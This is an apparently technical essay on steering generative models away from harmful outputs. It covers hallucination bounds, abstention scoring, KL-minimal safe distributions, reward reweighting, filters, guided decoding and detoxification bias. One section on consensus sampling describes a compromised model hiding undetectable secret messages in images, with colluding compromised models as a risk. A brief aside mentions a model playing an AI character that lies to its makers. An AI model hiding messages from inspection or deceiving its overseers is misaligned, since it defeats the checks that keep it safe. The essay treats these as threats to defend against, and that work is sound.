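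The radiotherapy model would do better to predict the outcome of each option, so that the doctor sees a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. Simply predicting a higher chance of survival would mislead doctors, and it wouldn't tell them which patients benefit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which only a forecast for each option can be right. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and that distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above one half is then wrong because few cases follow, and any other forecast is wrong because many do. A forecast of few cases with distancing and many without is correct whatever the government does.

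Such forecasts need suitable data. A hospital that has treated every patient has no records of untreated ones, so it would need a trial or evidence from elsewhere.

### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that fidelity to the learned distribution itself causes a model to hallucinate, meaning to produce plausible but false statements. The argument concerns arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from any rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

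Suppose the training data contain a million such statements, all true, and 200,000 of them appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, if 20% of the statements in a sample appear once, about 20% of future statements from the same source won't be in the sample. A model that matches its source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in its training data. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false, and there are vastly more false statements about lunch than true ones, so almost 20% of what the model generates will be false.

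More precisely, for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and in this example each document contains one fact. If there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19% of the time. Calibrated here means that statements the model generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in the text it learned from.

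Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that the model has no prompt, and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Some of these assumptions favor the model, since errors in the data would probably add falsehoods. The result doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, or facts that follow from rules, such as sums. It also depends on how probability is spread across the unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without a further assumption about this spread, a version of the bound is uninformative once the training data are large enough.

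In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. It avoids errors by giving up calibration in the sense above.

Departing from the learned distribution can make a model's answers more honest. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives every date equal probability. If it picks a date at random and states it as fact, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. "I don't know" may be a less typical continuation of the text, but it describes the model's uncertainty more accurately.

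The usual tests discourage this answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine simply marked answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, then awarding 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is:

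p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.6 points when the threshold is 50%, so it should answer. When the threshold is 90%, its expected score is -1, so it should abstain. Ideally the threshold would depend on how much damage a wrong answer could do, which varies between users and is hard to specify. A very high threshold is also a problem, because a model that never answers is useless.

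### Four cases

**Unsafe memory allocation.** A programmer who asks for a C function wants the model to perform a task, and gains nothing if it accurately imitates other programmers' mistakes. The model has no range of opinion to represent, and a solver can check whether the flaw exists. The model should add the overflow check but otherwise write the function as it normally would, since changing unrelated code could introduce new bugs. The check usually adds one line, which is occasionally redundant because another part of the program already limits n. If a teacher asked for an example of the flaw, the model should leave the check out.

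Suppose an aid agency asks a model whether fighting in a country will escalate over the next two weeks. Humanitarian organisations use such forecasts to allocate resources and protect civilians (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, 2025). A model that understates violence to make its forecast seem less harmful could leave people unprotected.

Calm is often the most likely outcome. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave models 310 real cases from five countries. Of these, 21% were escalations, meaning that deaths rose sharply over the following two weeks. Always predicting no escalation would have been right 79% of the time but missed every escalation. Llama 3.3, with a single prompt, caught about 25 of the 65 escalations and none of those in Myanmar. A system that diagnosed why the model was uncertain and responded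 accordingly caught about 44, but its scores imply that false alarms also rose, from about 90 to more than 120. Its F1 score, which combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.38. Predicting escalation every time would have scored 0.35, so much of the improvement may come from raising more alarms.

I think the model should give its best estimate of the probability and let the agency decide how cautious to be. If missing an escalation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so nobody needs to inflate the forecast. If the forecast might lead to a peacekeeping mission, the model should give separate probabilities with and without one.

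**A fictional villain.** A novelist asks for a scene in which a poisoner persuades a nurse to ignore a patient's symptoms. The scene is meant to depict a poisoner, so it would fail if the character were kind and truthful. The character's lies are not the model's own claims. The AI company Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", and the blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, counts them among the few exceptions to a strict rule of honesty.

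Even in fiction, a model has reason to depart from what it learned when the likely output includes something that would work outside the story. A real method for obtaining and giving an undetectable poison is just as dangerous in dialogue as in a manual, and the scene rarely needs it. The model can leave the method vague and keep the scene menacing. If it also softens the character, it should tell the novelist. Fiction also doesn't justify harmful output once the model can act. An AI character who lies to its makers in a novel is harmless, but a model playing that character with access to a company's email could do harm.

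Suppose someone asks a model how much paracetamol to give for a fever, without saying who has it. Suppose also that 70% of people who ask this are treating an adult and 30% a small child. The likeliest answer is the adult dose, which could seriously harm a child. Sampling answers in the same proportions isn't good enough either, because it matches the dose to the patient only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% for always giving the adult dose.

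Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, say that a model should abstain when it is uncertain because the question is ambiguous, but should look things up or receive more training when it is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. Here the model needs the patient's age and weight, which more medical knowledge wouldn't provide, so it should ask for them. If the user had given them and the model was unsure of the dose, it should consult a reliable source. Wrong doses are a frequent error in models' medical answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that non-experts can't easily detect them. They also warn that a model that hedges every answer gives users no useful signal, so once the model has the information it needs, it should state the dose plainly. If the patient may already have taken too much, it should tell the user to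 get emergency help before asking anything else.

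## Calculating the smallest change that meets a safety target

A developer who decides that a model should depart from its learned distribution must also decide how far. Suppose that, for some prompt, 80% of a reference model's outputs are harmful, 12% are useful and safe, 5% are safe but vague, and 3% are refusals. The developer wants to reduce the harmful share to at most 5%. Assume for now that everyone agrees which outputs are harmful.

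### The minimum total variation

If a safety change cuts the probability of the harmful outputs from 80% to 5%, the two distributions differ by 0.75 on that set of outputs. Total variation is the largest such difference over any set, so it is at least 0.75. In *SPOT*, Lee and colleagues prove the general rule:

total variation ≥ reference model's harmful share − target share

If the right-hand side is negative, as it is for a prompt with a harmful share of 3%, the minimum is zero.

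The rule also covers the many image checkers that give a score from 0 to 1 instead of a verdict. The average score equals the probability that an image scores at least t, averaged over every threshold t between 0 and 1. For each threshold, the images that reach it form a set, and the probability of that set differs between the two distributions by at most the total variation. Their average scores therefore differ by at most the same amount.

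In the example, moving 75 percentage points of probability from harmful outputs to safe ones achieves the minimum, whichever safe outputs receive it. But a change of that size doesn't guarantee safety, since it could move probability from some harmful outputs to others.

Under this rule, the smallest change is one that targets risky prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts resemble the example and the rest have a harmful share of 1%. Bringing every prompt to 5% or below takes an average total variation of at least 0.075, all of it on the risky 10%. If a developer instead changed the output distribution for every prompt by 0.075, the risky prompts would still have a harmful share of at least 72.5%. *SPOT* applies this reasoning to image generation by rewriting only risky prompts.

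### The closest safe distribution

Total variation says little about where the removed probability should go. Suppose the developer wants no harmful outputs at all. Here are four ways to get there:

| Change | Useful | Vague | Refusal | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on safety | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| Replace each harmful output with a refusal | 12% | 5% | 83% | 0.80 | 2.76 |
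| Always give a useful answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.88 | 2.12 |
| Always refuse | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.97 | 3.51 |

Conditioning on safety removes the harmful outputs and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.2, the safe share. Many deployed filters instead block a harmful output and show a refusal. Both changes have the minimum total variation, but conditioning has a much lower KL divergence. The changed model comes first in the KL figures because all four would be infinite in the reverse order.

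Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove that conditioning on safety always has the lowest KL divergence of any fully safe distribution. Let p be the reference distribution, a its safe share, and p_safe the conditioned distribution. Every safe output has probability a × p_safe(y) under p, so for any fully safe distribution r:

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln a + KL(r ‖ p_safe)

The first term is the same for every r. The second is never negative and is zero only when r equals p_safe. The minimum is therefore −ln 0.2 = ln 5, or about 1.61 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). Always refusing adds another ln(1/0.15), or about 1.90 nats.

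This minimum also determines how many draws it takes, on average, to find a safe output. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, note that drawing from the reference model until a safe output appears samples exactly from the conditioned distribution. With a safe share of 20%, the minimum is 1.61 nats and the average is e^1.61, or five, draws. If only one output in 10,000 were safe, the minimum would be 9.2 nats and the average would be 10,000 draws.

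On harmless prompts, conditioning changes little. The total variation distance between the original and conditioned distributions equals the share of outputs removed, so a filter that accepts 98% of a model's answers to a maths question can change the proportion of correct answers by at most 2 percentage points.

*THINKSAFE* uses these results to argue for training a model on its own safe answers, because another model's answers usually add KL divergence. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, this reduced the average failure rate on four safety tests from 48% to 30%, while reasoning accuracy fell from 45% to 44%. With SafeChain, which takes its training answers from a larger model, the failure rate was 45% and accuracy was 40%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL divergence, because *THINKSAFE* also told the model to refuse harmful prompts when generating its training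 answers, which changes the relative odds of its safe outputs.

If the developer tolerates 5% harm, the minimum is lower. KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one for the shift between the harmful and safe groups and one for any change in relative odds within each group. Keeping the odds within both groups unchanged makes the second part zero, which leaves:

0.05 × ln(0.05/0.8) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.2) ≈ 1.34 nats

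The resulting outputs are 5% harmful, 57% useful, about 24% vague and 14% refusals.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the general form of this solution. A developer chooses a feature of the outputs and the average value it should have. To get the distribution that meets this target and is closest to the original in KL divergence, multiply each original probability by e^(λ × feature), with λ set to produce the chosen average, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. When the feature is whether an output is harmful, this reduces the probability of every harmful output by the same factor relative to safe ones. The method also handles requirements that no single output can violate, such as having half of all texts mention a female character. If every output must meet the requirement, the solution is the original distribution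 conditioned on meeting it.

### How a reward reweights the reference model

Reward training with a KL penalty can also serve a safety target. For a reward r(y), the trained model π should maximise:

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ reference)

Here β sets the strength of the KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The updated distribution is:

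π*(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is optimal, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into J:

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that any other model scores below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) states that varying β gives the best achievable trade-offs between reward and KL divergence.

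In the running example, suppose safe outputs earn a reward of 0 and harmful ones −c. Reweighting multiplies the odds of harm by e^(−c/β). Cutting the probability of harm from 80% to 5% means reducing the odds from 4:1 to 1:19, a factor of 76, so c/β must be ln 76, or about 4.33. This gives the same distribution as before, with a KL divergence of 1.34 nats from the learned one. Some papers call β a temperature, but it is separate from the sampling temperature.

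Other targets need different ratios:

| Target harmful share | Required c/β | Minimum total variation | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 4.33 | 0.75 | 1.34 |
| 1% | 5.98 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| 0.1% | 8.29 | 0.799 | 1.60 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.80 | 1.61 |

Reducing the harmful share from 80% to 5% accounts for most of the distance from the reference model. Removing the remaining 5% adds only 0.27 nats, so a developer who accepts that harm to stay closer to the reference model gains little.

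A single penalty gives different results on different prompts. At a ratio of 4.33, a prompt with a harmful share of 99% would still produce harmful outputs 57% of the time, and it would need a ratio of 7.54 to reach the 5% target. A prompt that starts at 3%, which already meets the target, would fall to 0.04%. Developers who choose the penalty from an average harmful share should therefore check the worst prompts separately.

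Even after training, sampling settings can affect how much reward a model's outputs earn. *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) proves that in large batches of text from a model like π*, a higher average reward goes with a lower average log-probability under the reference model. This follows from the formula for π*, which makes an output's log-probability under π* equal to its log-probability under the reference model, plus r(y)/β, minus a constant. The average log-probability under π* hardly varies between large batches, so if the average reward is higher, the average log-probability under the reference model must be lower. The paper also reports this trade-off in openly available post-trained models, and finds that common sampling methods move text along it. A developer should therefore measure the harmful share with the settings that users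 will get.

### Why reweighting never reaches zero

Since e^(−c/β) is positive for any finite penalty, reweighting makes a harmful output less likely but not impossible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every action some probability if the reference model does. It presents this as protection against a model collapsing onto a few outputs, but the same property keeps harmful outputs possible. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning has this limit too, because the function that turns a model's scores into token probabilities never returns zero.

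Raising the penalty further may cause other problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is very small, training tends to push a model towards repeating a single acceptable output. A model can easily learn to do that, but may be unable to represent the conditioned distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that, in some cases, no efficient token-by-token model can match the conditioned distribution. For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, with a filter that keeps only correct solutions. To match the filtered distribution, a new model would have to write only solvable puzzles, which means determining whether each puzzle has a solution before attempting one. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find.

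Developers can add a filter to catch the harm that remains. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that a filter can't remove all harm either. They call a safety change *support-preserving* if every output that was possible before remains possible afterwards. They claim that after such a change, any filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt will let through some minimum amount of harm.

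A filter that preserves support and makes a limited number of queries can still reach zero harmful outputs if it recognises harm perfectly and can return a stock refusal when every draw is harmful. If it has to return one of its draws, it fails only when all of them are harmful. In the 80% example, this happens 41% of the time with 4 draws, 2.8% with 16, and less than once in a million with 64.

The test's mistakes matter much more. If it again misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, then in the example 8% of all draws would be harmful outputs that pass and 19% would be safe outputs that pass, so about 30% of what users receive would be harmful. More draws wouldn't help, because each accepted output carries the same risk. An imperfect test works far better on a model that is already fairly safe. If reweighting first reduced the harmful share to 5%, only about 0.55%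 of what users receive would be harmful.

Dutt and colleagues measured how much harm remained with several simple filters. For Llama 3.2 3B, the best filter reduced the rate of harmful outputs from 42% with one draw to 28% with 16, but only to 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, the rates were 24%, 12% and 9%. If 42% of the outputs for every prompt were harmful, a perfect filter with 16 draws would fail about once in a million times. The measured rates probably level off because the filters make mistakes and because some prompts produce almost only harmful outputs. The filters scored risk largely by keywords and simple features such as length. Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to decide which final outputs were harmful, so they may have counted some harmless outputs as harmful.

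### When there is no reliable test for harm

Some harms escape any test of the output alone. A compromised model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, and cryptographers have designed ways of doing this that no practical inspection can detect. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* proposes comparing the probabilities that several models give to the same output instead. The developer needs k models, an estimate s of how many are safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

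1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every model gives to this output.
3. Return the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If all R attempts fail, the algorithm abstains.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If they assign an output probabilities of 0.018, 0.020 and 0.022, it passes 95% of the time. If a compromised model assigns its own output a probability of 0.3 and the safe models assign it 0.0001 each, it passes about 0.1% of the time.

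In any one attempt, the probability of returning a particular output is the probability of drawing it multiplied by the probability of accepting it. This product equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the output's average probability under the s safest models. Adding up over all harmful outputs and R attempts gives the guarantee:

probability of a harmful output ≤ R × average harmful share of the s safest models

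The developer doesn't have to define harm or identify the safe models. If the two safe models each produce a harmful output once in a million times, the risk over ten attempts stays below one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

The guarantee offers little protection against harms that models typically learn. If every model has a harmful share of 80%, the bound is at least 80%. All seven models that Blain and Noiseux tested left out the overflow check in C code, so a consensus among them would probably leave it out too. Consensus sampling is better suited to harms that distinguish a bad model from the others, such as a vulnerability that someone has planted in one of them.

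How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, each attempt returns an output at least 10% of the time. The probability of abstaining after R attempts is then at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 attempts and 0.5% for 50. But allowing 50 attempts instead of 10 also makes the risk bound five times higher. For long texts, the overlap between separately trained models can be tiny, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. It is more practical for short answers, such as yes or no.

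A small experiment tested consensus sampling with three sources. The two safe sources were both the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, and on none when allowed four. This was an easy test, because the safe sources were identical and the compromised one gave all its probability to a single picture. Because there were only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%.

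*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the algorithm abstains too often and is vulnerable when compromised models collude. It proposes a version that returns one of the rejected outputs, instead of abstaining, when every attempt fails. This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to the probability that all attempts fail multiplied by the chance that the fallback output is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible, but if each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. The original algorithm stays safe when the models overlap this little because it abstains.

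### What the mathematics leaves open

All of these calculations except consensus sampling need a definition of harm, and changing the definition changes the answer. Suppose a stricter reviewer decides that two-thirds of the useful answers in the running example are also harmful. The safe share falls from 20% to 12%, and conditioning on safety now gives 33% useful answers, 42% vague ones and 25% refusals. The KL divergence from the learned distribution rises from 1.61 to 2.12 nats. Each result is the smallest possible change under its own definition of harm.

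Reviewers who compare a model's outputs often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* cites two projects in which they agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Sometimes the harm is inseparable from what the user wants, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge in *SPOT* that meeting the safety target may then conflict with preserving the meaning of the request. The formulas measure distance from the reference model and don't refer to what the user asked for.

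Developers also have to choose the reference model. To avoid reproducing copyrighted text, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits divergence from a weaker model trained only on permissively licensed text, while drawing on a stronger model for quality. A developer could likewise measure distance from a safe model instead of the risky one, but this is only a partial safeguard. If the safe model has a harmful share of 0.1%, a divergence limit of 1 nat still allows a harmful share of about 22%.

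Finally, KL divergence increases even when a change improves the answers. Conditioning on safety keeps vague answers at 25% because the reference model assigned them 5 percentage points of probability for every 12 it assigned to useful ones. Always giving a useful answer adds another 0.51 nats of divergence, but most users would probably consider the change well worth making.

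## Guiding generation away from harm while it runs

A developer may know which safe distribution is closest to the reference model but have no direct way to sample from it. *Guided decoding* approximates that distribution by adjusting output probabilities during generation, without changing the model's weights. It suits developers who can't retrain a model or whose safety rules change often, but it requires extra computation on every request.

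### Drawing several outputs and keeping one

Rejection sampling redraws until an output passes a safety test. In the running example, where 80% of outputs are harmful, this takes five draws on average but often many more. The first eight draws are all harmful 17% of the time (0.8^8), and a developer who wants a 99% chance of getting a safe output must allow up to 21 draws.

*Best-of-N* fixes the cost in advance. It draws N outputs, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite a limit on how far this can move a model from the reference:

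KL divergence ≤ ln N − 1 + 1/N

For eight draws, the limit is 1.20 nats. If the score only separates safe outputs from harmful ones, best-of-8 cuts the harmful share in the example from 80% to 17% and moves the model 0.92 nats from the learned distribution, the minimum for that share. A score that also ranks the safe outputs moves the model further, up to the limit.

Drawing more outputs also makes it more likely that a scorer's mistake determines which one is returned. Suppose the scorer gives its highest score to one unusual kind of harmful output, which the model produces once in 1,000 draws. Best-of-8 returns it 0.8% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. Aminian and colleagues study a softer version that picks among the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score). If one of eight outputs is the harmful one, with a score of 1, and the other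 seven score 0.9, ordinary best-of-8 always returns the harmful one, while the soft version with β = 10 returns it 28% of the time. They find that softening helps most when the scorer is poor. With an accurate scorer, it mainly lets through outputs that are worse than the top-scoring one.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each output by its helpfulness minus λ times its harmfulness, whereas a score for safety alone would favour refusals. They choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the average harm just meets a limit. For Llama 3.2 3B this gave λ = 0.6. With no penalty, best-of-N picked very harmful answers, and with λ = 2 the answers became less helpful for little gain in safety. The limit applies to the average over prompts, so answers to some prompts may still far exceed it.

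### Changing the odds of each token

If an output turns harmful in its first sentence, generating the rest wastes computation. Guidance can act earlier by changing the probability of each token:

P(token | text so far, safe ending) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(safe ending | text so far, token)

The second factor is the chance that the finished output will be safe if the model adds this token and then continues as usual. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove a general version of this rule for any score on finished outputs. Applied at every step with the correct chances, it samples exactly from the conditioned distribution. Here is one step with invented numbers:

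| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of a safe ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% | 37.5% |
| C | 20% | 100% | 20% | 50% |

Token A loses probability because of what usually follows it, not because it is harmful in itself. The true chance of a safe ending is a sum over every possible continuation, so a developer has to train an estimator for it.

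Many methods also have a strength setting, which is in effect an exponent on the probability of a safe ending. An exponent of 1 gives the table above, while an exponent of 3 gives C 84% of the probability and A 0.2%. The higher exponent goes further than conditioning on safety requires and discards many harmless outputs that began in a risky way.

Early versions of the rule date from 2020 and 2021. GeDi combined a language model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two others. FUDGE multiplied token probabilities by the output of a classifier that reads partial text, which is close to the formula above. DExperts adjusted token scores with a pair of models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert".

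### What detoxification cost in 2021

These methods reduced toxicity scores, but two studies found that much of the resulting harm fell on some groups of people. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 and measured *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

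One method, PPLM, repeatedly adjusts the model's internal state using a toxicity classifier. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, the gap grew as the strength setting increased. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent white-aligned English, and under strong detoxification the ratio reached almost 400.

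Crowdworkers also compared the guided models' continuations with GPT-2's. More than 80% of them found GeDi's less relevant to the topic, and they preferred GeDi's for relevance only half as often for African-American English prompts as for white-aligned ones. The general loss of relevance probably arose in part because Xu and colleagues trained the methods on website comments and tested them on tweets. That doesn't obviously explain the gap between dialects, since the test texts for both were tweets.

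Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. More accurate sampling wouldn't have solved this, because a decoder that conditions perfectly on a biased classifier still removes the harmless text that the classifier labels toxic.

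Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar drawback with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Their simplest method sampled up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But the methods that lowered the scores also made the models worse at covering text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

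Newer token-level methods better estimate where a partial text is heading. Chittepu and colleagues compared three. ARGS scores partial answers with a model trained only on complete ones, and PARGS relies on the assumption that every fragment of a preferred answer is preferable. CD-Q learns to predict the final score from a partial answer, as the rule requires, and it performed best. But all three gave less helpful answers than the unguided model, as rated by dedicated scoring models. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the decoding methods, and a fine-tuned model, Safe-RLHF, did better still.

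That comparison used small models, and some of its results depend on which model judged the outputs. GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-N similar ratings whatever the penalty for harm, perhaps because its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness mostly rose and fell together. It still ranked the fine-tuned models highest. On this evidence, a developer who has the compute for the extra samples should try best-of-N before token-level guidance. Developers who can retrain the model may not need either method.

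### Why blocking harmful tokens distorts the output

A simpler approach blocks a token only when it would break a rule, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Every output then obeys the rule, but the relative odds of those outputs no longer match the ones the model originally gave them.

Suppose a model begins its answer with opening A half of the time and opening B the other half. Continuations are safe 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The harmful tokens come late, so a decoder that blocks them leaves the openings at 50/50. Conditioning on safety multiplies each opening's probability by the share of its continuations that are safe, which gives 5% for A and 45% for B. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 10% for A and 90% for B.

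| | Opening A | Opening B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Late blocking | 50% | 50% | 1.20 |
| Conditioning on safety | 10% | 90% | 0.69 |

The two changes would score the same on a safety test, since neither ever produces a harmful output. But late blocking produces answers with opening A five times as often as it should, and all of those answers have continuations that the model would otherwise rarely produce.

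Those continuations can be very strange. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can obey it up to "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then has no sensible way to go on. The missing overflow check in C code could cause the same trouble. If a decoder blocks the bare multiplication in `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` unless a check precedes it, then by the time the block takes effect, the model has already passed the natural place for the check. It might then request a fixed amount of memory instead, which would avoid the multiplication overflow but still be wrong.

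Blocking can also fail to produce a valid output. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that must write JSON, a structured data format, and keeps opening brackets. Each bracket is legal because the model could still close it later, but the output reaches its length limit before the model closes them.

### Correcting the distortion

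*Sequential Monte Carlo* restores the right odds by generating many partial texts side by side. At each step, the algorithm does three things:

1. It extends every partial text by one token, with forbidden tokens blocked.
2. It gives each text a weight equal to the total probability that the model had assigned to the allowed tokens.
3. It draws a new set of texts from the old set in proportion to these weights, so that promising texts multiply and unpromising ones disappear.

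Of 1,000 partial texts, about 500 start with each opening. When the block takes effect, the texts with opening A get a weight of 0.1 and those with opening B get 0.9. The new set has about 100 texts with opening A and 900 with opening B, the same proportions as conditioning on safety would give.

The algorithm is less accurate when it runs fewer texts. If it runs four and returns one of the survivors, opening A appears 17% of the time instead of 10%, mainly because one time in sixteen all four texts start with A, leaving no text with opening B to copy.

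The algorithm needs fewer texts if it can detect early which ones are likely to become harmful. Zhao and colleagues train a function to estimate the final score from a partial text, so that resampling can favour opening B before any harmful token appears. A poor estimate makes the algorithm less efficient but doesn't change the distribution it approaches as the number of texts grows, because the last step uses the real score. Zhao and colleagues also used the method to sample undesirable outputs deliberately, which helps test a model for rare harms.

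Dang and colleagues improve the way the algorithm proposes tokens. Their decoder blocks any token after which the model can't finish a valid output within the length limit. A stronger version also uses a small statistical model, trained to imitate the language model, to estimate how probable a valid ending is. In tests on function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords, the algorithm needed far fewer partial texts with these proposals than with ordinary blocking. The method only works for rules that a simple machine with a fixed number of states can check, such as a list of banned words, which excludes rules like "Don't help with fraud".

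For other rules, a developer may have only a program that accepts or rejects a given text. Running it on every next token is slow, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' *adaptive weighted rejection sampling* draws one token and tests it. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. This produces the same token probabilities as checking the whole vocabulary, usually after a few tests.

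Sequential Monte Carlo still needs the total probability of the allowed tokens, which the algorithm hasn't calculated. Lipkin and colleagues therefore continue drawing until a second token passes, and use this estimate:

allowed probability ≈ (1 − probability of tokens rejected before the first pass) / (1 + total rejections)

Suppose one forbidden token has probability 0.9 and one allowed token has probability 0.1. The formula gives 0.05 in 90% of runs, 0.5 in 9% and 1 in 1%. A single estimate is poor, but the average is exactly 0.1, and sequential Monte Carlo only requires the average to be correct.

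Lipkin and colleagues tested this on tasks such as database queries and molecule design, where a program can check whether a partial output has already failed. Harm is often harder to judge from a partial output, since a writer may quote an insult and then condemn it in the same sentence.

### Guiding diffusion models

An image diffusion model has no next token, so guidance acts on the noise that the model removes at each step. The model estimates this noise once with the user's prompt and once without, and standard samplers exaggerate the difference to make the picture match the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion, as Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set it out, subtracts a further term for an unsafe concept:

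noise = e(no prompt) + ω × [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)] − γ × [e(unsafe) − e(no prompt)]

Here e is the model's noise estimate and ω is the strength of the prompt. The safety strength γ varies across the picture and is zero wherever the picture isn't moving towards the unsafe concept.

Kil and colleagues object that a single term has to represent many different harms. A low γ lets some unsafe content through, while a high γ removes harmless features too. Their own method divides a concept such as sexual content into narrower groups, locates each group in the picture and pushes only that area towards a paired alternative, such as a clothed person. In their tests, it removed unsafe content better than other methods that don't change the model's weights.

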